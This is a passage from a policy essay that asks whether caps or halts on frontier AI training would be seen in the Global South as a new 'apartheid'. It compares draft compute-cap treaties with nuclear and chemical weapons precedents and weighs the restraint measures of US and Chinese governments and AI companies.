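The "apartheid" charge is most relevant to draft treaties that limit training, the process in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which makes it possible to set a limit. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning any AI system developed with more than an agreed amount of computing. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States,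 have written a much more detailed draft. Its main limits are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list.
- Nobody may run more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that advances AI towards superintelligence.

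Existing models would stay in use, but their owners could train them further only within a stricter limit of 10^23 operations. There would be exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The halt would last until the dangers had passed, possibly for decades.

### Who is asking?

A stigma works only if its audience accepts the people passing judgement, so it matters where a campaign's signatories come from. The red lines campaign's page features 65 of its more than 300 individual signatories. Seven of those 65 work or have held office in Latin America, Africa or Southeast Asia. They are former presidents of Colombia and Peru, a former Argentine minister, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, two Nigerians, and the head of a research centre based in South Africa. Four more work at Chinese institutions, and none of the 65 works at an Indian one.

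The campaign's organisational supporters are more varied, and include groups from Bangladesh, Nepal, the Gambia, Nigeria and Brazil, as well as an Indian society for AI and law. Ressa announced the call at the UN. But Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) names three main organisers: one in Paris, one at Berkeley in California, and The Future Society, a non-profit with staff in several countries.

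The superintelligence statement looks more Western. The Future of Life Institute's announcement does not break down the signatures by country, but Hardin names about 25 supporters, none of whom works in the Global South. They include a retired American admiral, two evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute's newsletter also lists Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Asia Times described the signatories as "mostly Western" and contrasted their worries with the way people discuss AI in China.

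This makes the warning easy to dismiss as advice from rich countries, though it doesn't make the warning wrong. In February 2026, as governments gathered in New Delhi for an AI summit, Hunt, a member of the British House of Lords, argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead a pause. The red lines campaign had also suggested that states use the summit to endorse their first red lines, but India, the host, was more interested in spreading access to AI.

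### How equal is the draft treaty?

Scher and colleagues' draft has some of the features that separate an equal rule from a hierarchy. American, Chinese and Indian laboratories would all face the same training cap. Inspectors would monitor large groups of chips in every member country. India wanted nuclear plants to be inspected on the same equal basis in the 1960s, but did not get this.

The draft does badly on who makes the decisions. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, starting with two members, the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. The council would also have to approve challenge inspections of sites where someone suspects cheating, so as the draft is worded, either country could block an inspection of itself.

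Scher and colleagues say openly that this "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". They expect the council could later add other powerful states, and they argue that a small group can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. These reasons are sensible, but the United States and the Soviet Union also had sensible reasons for drafting the NPT together, and Trivedi still complained about the result.

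Countries that stayed out of the agreement would fare worse than India did under the NPT. Only members could own or operate the AI chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence. Members would block chip exports to everyone else, and could escalate from sanctions to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. India kept building reactors after it refused the NPT, slowly and with some difficulty, whereas a country that refused this agreement could lose the means to run large AI systems at all, even for purposes the agreement allows.

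This severity has a good reason. The NPT has lasted with four nuclear-armed states outside it. But if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single country building it could kill everyone, so an agreement with four exceptions would be useless. However, a country's consent means less the more a rule depends on every country obeying it, and consent was one of the best answers to the charge of nuclear apartheid.

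### What a training cap does to the gap

Suppose a leading company can train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and a rule limits newcomers to 10^26. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The newest models have probably used more, but their makers seldom publish the number.

The leader starts with five times as much computing as the newcomer. If the leader's computing then grows fourfold a year while the newcomer stays at the cap, the leader will have 320 times as much after three years (5 × 4 × 4 × 4). Fourfold growth is now at the bottom of the plausible range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the leader would have 625 times as much after three years.

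The table compares this with three rules that apply to everyone. The gap is the computing used to build the leader's best model, divided by the most a newcomer is allowed to use.

| Rule | Gap at the start | Gap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Only newcomers capped, at 10^26 | 5 times | 625 times |
| Everyone capped at 10^26, existing models kept | 5 times | 5 times |
| Everyone capped at 10^26, larger models retired | None | None |
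| Everyone capped at 10^24, existing models kept | 500 times | 500 times |

The first rule is the same arrangement as the NPT's, and nobody who defended it could expect India's government to listen. The third is like the Chemical Weapons Convention because the leaders would have to give up what they already have.

The second rule is close to the universal halt in production that Trivedi asked for in 1967. It freezes a fivefold lead, which a newcomer might tolerate. It would probably also leave most newcomers better off than having no rule, because few could afford to keep up with fivefold growth.

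The last row uses the cap from Scher and colleagues' draft, and I find it the most troubling for their case. The rule is formally equal, but the leader keeps a model trained with 500 times more computing than anyone else may use. That gap is almost as large as the one the openly discriminatory rule produces in three years. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and a cap that is too high could be fatal. But lowering the cap to make the treaty safer also makes the frozen lead larger. Pakistan objected to a ban on producing bomb material because it too would have frozen an existing lead.

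A 625-fold gap in computing doesn't make a model 625 times better. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued while the leaders' models didn't improve, a newcomer training at the cap could make up a fivefold deficit in about a year and a half, and a 500-fold deficit in under six years.

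The draft treaty would prevent this catching up by restricting the research behind it. The reason is again safety. If efficiency kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and inspectors could not watch them all. But efficiency is also the cheapest way for a poorer country to compete. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The improvement came from pruning and cleaning up the data. A government in the Global South could accept a ban on giant data centres more easily than limits on which ideas its researchers may pursue.

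### Why the charge would find an audience

A few countries dominate AI even more than the nuclear powers dominated the bomb in 1968. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. Five American companies owned 71 percent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models.

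Spending is just as uneven. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), up from $433 million in all of 2023. India's main AI programme has a total budget of a little over $1 billion. A norm adopted now would therefore come when it was already very clear who was ahead, as the NPT did nearly four years after China's first nuclear test.

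AI also has far more civilian uses than the bomb. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still use nuclear power if it could get the reactors. But the research that might lead to superintelligence would often also produce a better medical assistant or a model that works well in Yoruba. Scher and colleagues say they want the restrictions to be narrow, and admit that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". Many governments would group frontier AI with the peaceful technologies in which Trivedi found inequality intolerable.

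Some of these countries have already spent money and staked their prestige on building their own AI. In February 2026, India and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a supercomputer in India. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) expects it to be among the country's most powerful for AI. The Emirates are paying, the chips are American, and India's rules will govern the data. Joshi doubts that countries like these can ever be fully independent in AI. She finds that they want independence for security, growth, and systems that fit their languages and cultures.

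The supercomputer shows how low the draft treaty's cap is. Its planned speed is 8 exaflops, or 8 × 10^18 operations a second. At full speed, which real machines never sustain, it would pass 10^24 operations in a day and a half and reach 10^26 in nearly five months. By Scher and colleagues' conversion, the machine equals roughly 8,000 H100 chips, about 500 times the number that would require monitoring. The largest known AI data centre, in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

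An Indian politician could use these numbers without understanding them. The government would have to tell voters that inspectors would be stationed at a new national supercomputer to stop it from training a model far smaller than ones Americans already owned. Critics elsewhere already use similar language. An opinion piece only about AI standards, published on the American site Common Dreams, warned that Western control of them could become "a new form of technological hegemony".

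### Why it might not stick

For now, a cap would fall almost entirely on American and Chinese companies. According to Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok 3, in February 2025, and there should be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If the cap were 10^26, hardly anyone in the Global South would have to cancel a project. India is not close to building a rival to Claude Fable 5.2, whereas the NPT would have stopped it from making a nuclear device that it managed to build six years later.

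This argument is weaker than it looks, because few governments judge a permanent rule by what they can do when they sign it. In 1968 most NPT members had no prospect of building a bomb either, and some still resented the treaty decades later. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the reason for including those countries, which is that they could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next would probably catch up in a couple of years. If other countries are only two years behind, they would be giving up a real prospect of building frontier AI.

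A better answer is that people could keep using AI even if development stopped. Farmers, hospitals and software companies in Nigeria could keep using today's models under all the proposals above. Those models would also become cheaper to run for a while. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. The draft treaty would restrict some of the research behind this decline, so the decline might slow.

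Permission to use a model does not guarantee that anyone will supply it. Scher and colleagues include preserving access to AI's benefits in their preamble, and they suggest offering members access to computing as an incentive to join. But the companies and governments that own the existing models would still decide who could use them. After the June 2026 order, Indian ministers would be unlikely to take a promise of access on trust. Countries would be more likely to accept a norm against building if it included an enforceable right of access. The NPT promised such a right for peaceful nuclear technology but delivered it unevenly.

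The strongest reply to the charge is that frontier AI also endangers people in countries that don't build it. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* argues that nobody has found a reliable way to keep the most advanced models acting on good values, and that the result could be great loss of life or even human extinction. People in Dhaka would die along with people in San Francisco, despite having had no say in whether the models were built. On this view, a norm against building them protects non-holders most of all, because others are imposing the risk on them.

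Trivedi could have said the same about nuclear war and still refused the treaty, because countries that share a danger can still disagree about who should give up what. But an important difference is that a government can believe having its own bomb makes it safer, as Jaswant Singh did. If nobody can control superintelligence, having it wouldn't make any country safer, so a country kept from building it would lose nothing of value.

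Much therefore depends on whether governments believe the technology is uncontrollable. If they think an owner could control superintelligence, they will see it as the greatest strategic prize ever, and others can ask a new version of Singh's question: why should anyone trust Washington or Beijing to be closest to it? American and Chinese leaders mostly act as if it can be controlled, since both countries are racing to build it. This undercuts the warning more than any criticism from the Global South could.

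That could change if the leaders stopped first. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Two models, DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used four to five times more computing than it would allow. Some support for limits also comes from inside the industry. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed the red lines call as an organisation, Anthropic's head of information security signed it as an individual, and several leading companies have since backed plans to pace development. A rule that visibly restricted OpenAI and DeepSeek more than anyone in India would be hard to describe as apartheid, though the charge would be easier to make once people remembered that those companies had kept their existing models.

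### Different countries, different losses

India has the most reason to make the charge and the most practice. It wants its own models, partly as insurance and partly for status, and Jaishankar has already said that each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem. But India's record suggests it would bargain as well as protest. It accepted the chemical weapons ban, which set the same rules for every country, and it accepted special treatment in nuclear trade when that was available. Offering India a seat on the Executive Council might quickly quiet its objections without resolving those of other countries.

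A cap would affect the Gulf states soonest. Epoch AI lists Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10^25 operations. That is about a ninth of the illustrative 10^26 cap but 11 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have the money to use much more computing than that, and the Emirates now help to build computing abroad. Both also depend heavily on American chips, so they would probably negotiate in private before denouncing a cap. The Emirates negotiated a similar deal over uranium enrichment in 2009.

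Brazil has less at stake in the AI race. Its diplomats once objected to the NPT over development and rank, and that objection applies easily to AI. Yet Brazil later joined the treaty, and its representatives have taken part in the red lines campaign's workshops, as have representatives from India and Singapore. Brazil could plausibly support a halt that applied equally to all countries and had a foreseeable end, but lead the opposition to one run by two countries.

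The members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, want different things, so a common position on a halt seems unlikely. Singapore is rich, belongs to the American-led supply-chain group and hosted one of the workshops on red lines. Malaysia wants to share in creating AI and worries about being left with only the data centres and the electricity bills. A training cap might reduce demand for those data centres, which would hurt Malaysia as a host even if it narrowed the gap Malaysia complains about.

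Most African governments have the least frontier development to lose. Their immediate problems are the price of computing, unreliable electricity and models that work badly in African languages. All 54 African states support the treaty banning nuclear weapons, so they have no general objection to prohibiting a dangerous technology. But that treaty puts the heaviest duties on the states that have the weapons, while a training cap that left American and Chinese models in place would put the heaviest burden on countries without such models. African governments might still accept a cap if it came with cheap, dependable access to those models. A charge of apartheid would be useful to them mainly for negotiating better terms.

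### What does the public want?

A poll of Americans that the Future of Life Institute published with its statement found that 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 percent supported the existing, unregulated pace. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because the 95 percent could include people who had no opinion or who objected only to the lack of regulation.

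An American poll also can't show whether the idea would be popular in Lagos or Jakarta. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI's growing place in daily life, but only 16 percent in South Korea were. Worry therefore doesn't follow wealth closely, since Brazilians were about as worried as Americans and far more worried than South Koreans.

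Pew asked about feelings, though, and a worried person may still want their country to build the technology. People who favour a halt may also change their minds when they learn who would keep the existing models. A fair test would be to describe the rules in the table above to people in richer and poorer countries and ask which they would accept.

Pew found a clearer divide in how much people had heard about AI. Roughly half of adults in rich countries such as Japan, Germany and the United States had heard a lot, compared with 14 percent in India and 12 percent in Kenya. Where so few people have followed the subject, politicians and officials have a good deal of freedom to define a halt as protection or as apartheid.

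## What would the leading AI powers have to give up to be believed?

A halt to frontier AI would look less like apartheid if other countries could see the United States and China giving something up for it. Governments and companies already describe much of what they do as restraint, but the losses often fall on others.

### Four acts called restraint

A company can withhold a model from the public, and a government can deny it to foreigners. Either can also slow its own side's development or give up something it already has. People use the same word for all of these acts, but they burden different people.

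| Act | Who bears most of the cost | What the holder keeps | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model from the public | Would-be users, at home and abroad | The model, for its own use | Anthropic's pause in general releases |
| Denying a model to foreigners | People and organisations abroad | The model and its home market | The June order, as written |
| Slowing one's own development | The developer | Everything it has already built | Anthropic's delay in training its next model |
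| Giving up a capability | The owner | Nothing of the kind it gave up | None in frontier AI |

Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen out dangerous requests. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this delayed some launches, so the company has probably lost sales. But it can still use the unreleased models internally. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. Withholding such models protects the public, but if they help with research in the meantime, it also widens the gap between the company and everyone else.

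Denial is harder on outsiders because others keep using the technology that outsiders have lost access to. In 1946 the US Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bomb. Britain then built its own bomb alone and tested it in 1952.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, an American spy agency, for offensive cyber operations. A foreign government that feared being the target of such operations would hardly see that month's order on Anthropic's models as American self-restraint.

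A developer that slows down loses part of its lead over close rivals. Outsiders lose something too, since any benefits arrive later. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried slowing down in late 1958, when they all stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty. They kept their arsenals, and the pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks.

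Giving up a capability is the hardest concession to fake, at least with physical weapons. After South Africa dismantled its bombs, IAEA inspectors could compare its production records with the material that was left. No leading company or government seems to have retired a frontier model as a concession, and if one did, it could not easily prove that it had kept no copy. Outsiders would more easily believe a sacrifice that inspectors can count, such as chips taken out of service.

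### What Washington and Beijing have done

American officials have said openly that they want to stay ahead. Ahmad, writing in Pakistan, quotes the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House's technology chief, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI. By Ahmad's account, Kratsios preferred separate deals in which Washington decides what each country gets.

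In September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on safety. It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, but Trump described it only as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By early December Congress had passed no law to back the accord.

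These policies would make it very hard for American diplomats to ask India to forgo frontier AI, because critics could quote them to show that the United States means to keep its advantage for good. When Jaswant Singh made the same charge against the nuclear powers in 1998, he had to argue that this was their intention.

China's government talks much more about sharing. But in October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website or an app. A country that wants "sovereign" AI usually wants to run a model on its own computers, and the draft would control that use. The country could still rent access from a Chinese company, but the company could later withdraw it. The draft exempts technology that is already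 public, so the many Chinese models that anyone can download would remain available.

China's commerce ministry said one aim of its draft export controls was to prevent misuse, which is also the usual American reason for such controls. Either government may be right about the danger. But export controls deny technology to foreigners, and the Chinese draft would not stop a Chinese company from training a stronger model for use at home.

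The two governments have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't limit what either side builds.

### What the companies have offered

Most offers to slow down have come from the companies and their staff. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted to make sure a slowdown would be possible later, but as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

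Amodei called for a slowdown in September and outlined a law on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development. The most specific limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. The law would also let the government block training or releases.

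The wait is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had just found signs of this loop at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

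For now, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei says the wait may get longer. Suppose a company now develops each model in 90 days, half the time it used to take. If all its research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would leave it working at about 1.7 times its old pace, a 60-day wait would leave it at 1.2 times, and a 90-day wait would return it to the old pace. In practice, staff and older models would keep working through the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller.

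Anthropic has given up more through its other measures. It has delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is also moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, including some of the senior people who made its models more capable. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

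If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay is a real sacrifice in its race with Google because it gives up half that lead. But a country that is several years behind gains almost nothing from the delay, so the sacrifice may not impress people in Nairobi.

### Restraint or a protected lead?

The best reason to believe the companies is that they have asked governments to restrict them. Amodei wants inspectors in Anthropic's offices and officials with the power to stop its next model. Someone who cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to ask for either. He also delayed training before any law required it, in the same month that Anthropic sold shares to the public and needed to please new investors. The rules he proposes would apply first to frontier companies, none of which is in the Global South.

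David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while the many businesses that customise small models cannot, and a start-up in Bengaluru might agree. How much this affects small firms depends on which training runs the law covers. If it covered only the most expensive ones, nearly all small firms would be exempt. Sacks also advises a president who wants American dominance, so he has his own reasons to oppose a slowdown.

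Commentators who don't share those reasons are suspicious too. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a column in the conservative Washington Examiner, that big business doesn't need to capture these rules because it created them. Noah (2026) supports regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

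Anthropic's timing has not helped its credibility. It suggested a pause in June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy. By September, according to Basu, Anthropic had laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its draft prospectus, where it also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

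For people outside the United States, the things Amodei would not give up are the more revealing part of his essay. He thinks pausing AI would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Those controls target China, but the chip tiers of 2025 showed how easily they can spread to countries like India.

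He also wants democratic governments and industry to set the pace of AI development together. India might qualify as a democracy, but many other governments in the Global South would not. He may well be right to fear what an authoritarian government would do with the technology. But he is asking outsiders to accept that some states are fit to build it first and others are not, and people used the same argument to defend some states' nuclear weapons as "responsible".

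Both readings can be true, since someone can sincerely fear a technology and also prefer rules that keep their own company ahead. If Amodei's plan worked perfectly, American companies would develop AI more slowly and still keep their lead. That would make everyone safer, including people in Dhaka, but it would do little to persuade the government there that the rules were equal.

In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down but to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Though he probably didn't mean to help, his remark suggests a useful test of whether a company will limit itself without conditions. Anthropic's training delay passes because it did not depend on a new law or on its rivals doing the same. Its 14-day wait also passes, but is a much smaller sacrifice.

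### A common ceiling

A limit that applies to everyone answers the charge of hierarchy most directly, because it leaves no separate class of permitted builders. OpenAI's leaders have moved some way towards one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. But they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so their ceiling would be well above today's models.

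The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was the same for both countries, and it was high enough that both kept testing new weapons for years.

A low ceiling, by contrast, can preserve the leaders' advantage, like the training caps, if they keep models that nobody else may now build. A common ceiling therefore fully answers the charge only if the leaders give up their models above it, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to destroy the chemical weapons they already held.

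### Leaders going first

The Chemical Weapons Convention, too, nearly let some countries keep weapons that it denied to others. During the negotiations, the United States wanted to keep 2 percent of its stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined. In May 1991, President George H.W. Bush dropped that demand and promised to destroy the entire stockpile once the treaty was in force. Negotiators finished the text the following year.

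Bush's decision removed an obvious objection, but it probably wasn't the only reason the talks succeeded. The Cold War was ending, and the United States could do without its chemical weapons because it had far more powerful ones. The leaders in AI think they are building the most powerful technology, and they worry that a close rival would use any pause to overtake them.

Going first gives other countries a reason to believe that the leaders will keep their side of a rule, but it does not make the rule more equal. The nuclear record suggests that even going first wins only modest support. A new president or chief executive can reverse a voluntary step, as the Bush administration did with the disarmament promises of 2000. Anthropic could likewise lengthen its 14-day wait next year or drop it.

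### Inspecting the leaders

Inspecting the leading AI companies would answer the old complaint about one-sided inspections, and the superpowers have accepted intrusive checks before. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket plant in Utah and American inspectors lived near one in Votkinsk, Russia. They monitored what left the plants for 13 years.

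Amodei's evaluators would go further, because they would work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has already begun working with some. But other countries may not be able to see what the evaluators find. In its November report, METR noted that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but it means the Brazilian government, for example, would have to trust an American non-profit that an American company had agreed to let in.

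The missile treaty had a similar limit, because the Americans and Soviets inspected only each other. An international team could do what chemical weapons inspectors do and examine sensitive evidence without publishing it. The companies would resist, because an inspector from a rival country might take home what they learned, and AI research is much easier to copy than a missile.

### An end date for the privilege

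An end date can answer the complaint that inequality is permanent if it applies to the holders' exemption rather than to the limits. The limits in the US–Russian arms treaties had an end date, and nothing replaced them when New START expired in February 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention set an end date for the holders' permission to keep their old weapons, but none for the ban. The United States therefore still had to destroy its stockpile after missing its extended deadline, and it finished in July 2023, eleven years late.

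An AI agreement could use the second approach by letting the leaders keep their existing models for a fixed period, perhaps three years, and then requiring them to retire any above the common limit. This would give businesses and hospitals time to switch. The weakness is that the leaders would still be powerful when the deadline arrived and could press other countries to drop it. The NPT also began with a fixed term, and in 1995 the nuclear powers persuaded the other members to extend it indefinitely.

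### Votes for countries without frontier AI

Equal rules can still seem imposed if a few countries write and interpret them. Countries in Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean hold 26 of the 41 seats on the Executive Council of the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. If one country in the treaty demands a surprise inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, so no single power can block an inspection of itself. Under Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty, however, the United States or China could block an inspection alone.

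A strong right may go unused, though. No member asked for a surprise inspection during the convention's first 25 years. And if countries without frontier AI could outvote the leaders, the leaders might refuse to join, as every nuclear-armed state has done with the nuclear ban treaty. The Montreal Protocol's separate majorities for developed and developing countries look like a better compromise, because they let either group block a decision without giving any single country a veto.

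Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed something less formal. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on AI rules in 2027, when Britain chairs it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His starting principle is that humans must always keep control over AI. India, Brazil and Indonesia would help to write the rules because they belong to the G20, but Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh don't have seats of their own. Burnham calls Britain an "honest broker", but he also calls it "America's closest ally", and Britain is itself a nuclear-weapon state.

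### Guaranteed access to benefits

Guaranteed access to AI models compensates countries for their lower place in a hierarchy, but it leaves the hierarchy in place. It may still be worth more to many of them than formal equality, because a hospital in Lagos, for example, needs a dependable model much more than it needs Nigeria to have the right to train one.

The closest nuclear precedent is the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which the agency stocked with low-enriched uranium in 2019. A country that is meeting its inspection duties can apply to buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for reasons other than a commercial or technical dispute. The agency owns the fuel, so a supplier like the United States can't simply withhold it. But the bank holds only about enough fuel for one large reactor, and the offer did not satisfy Iran, which wanted to enrich its own uranium.

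An international body could hold copies of AI models in the same way and run them for members whose access a supplier had cut off. That would give Indian officials a much firmer assurance than the verbal one they received in June. It would also create another place where a dangerous model could be stolen. Uranium keeps for decades, but a stored model would fall behind newer ones within months, so the companies would have to promise the body every new model they released.
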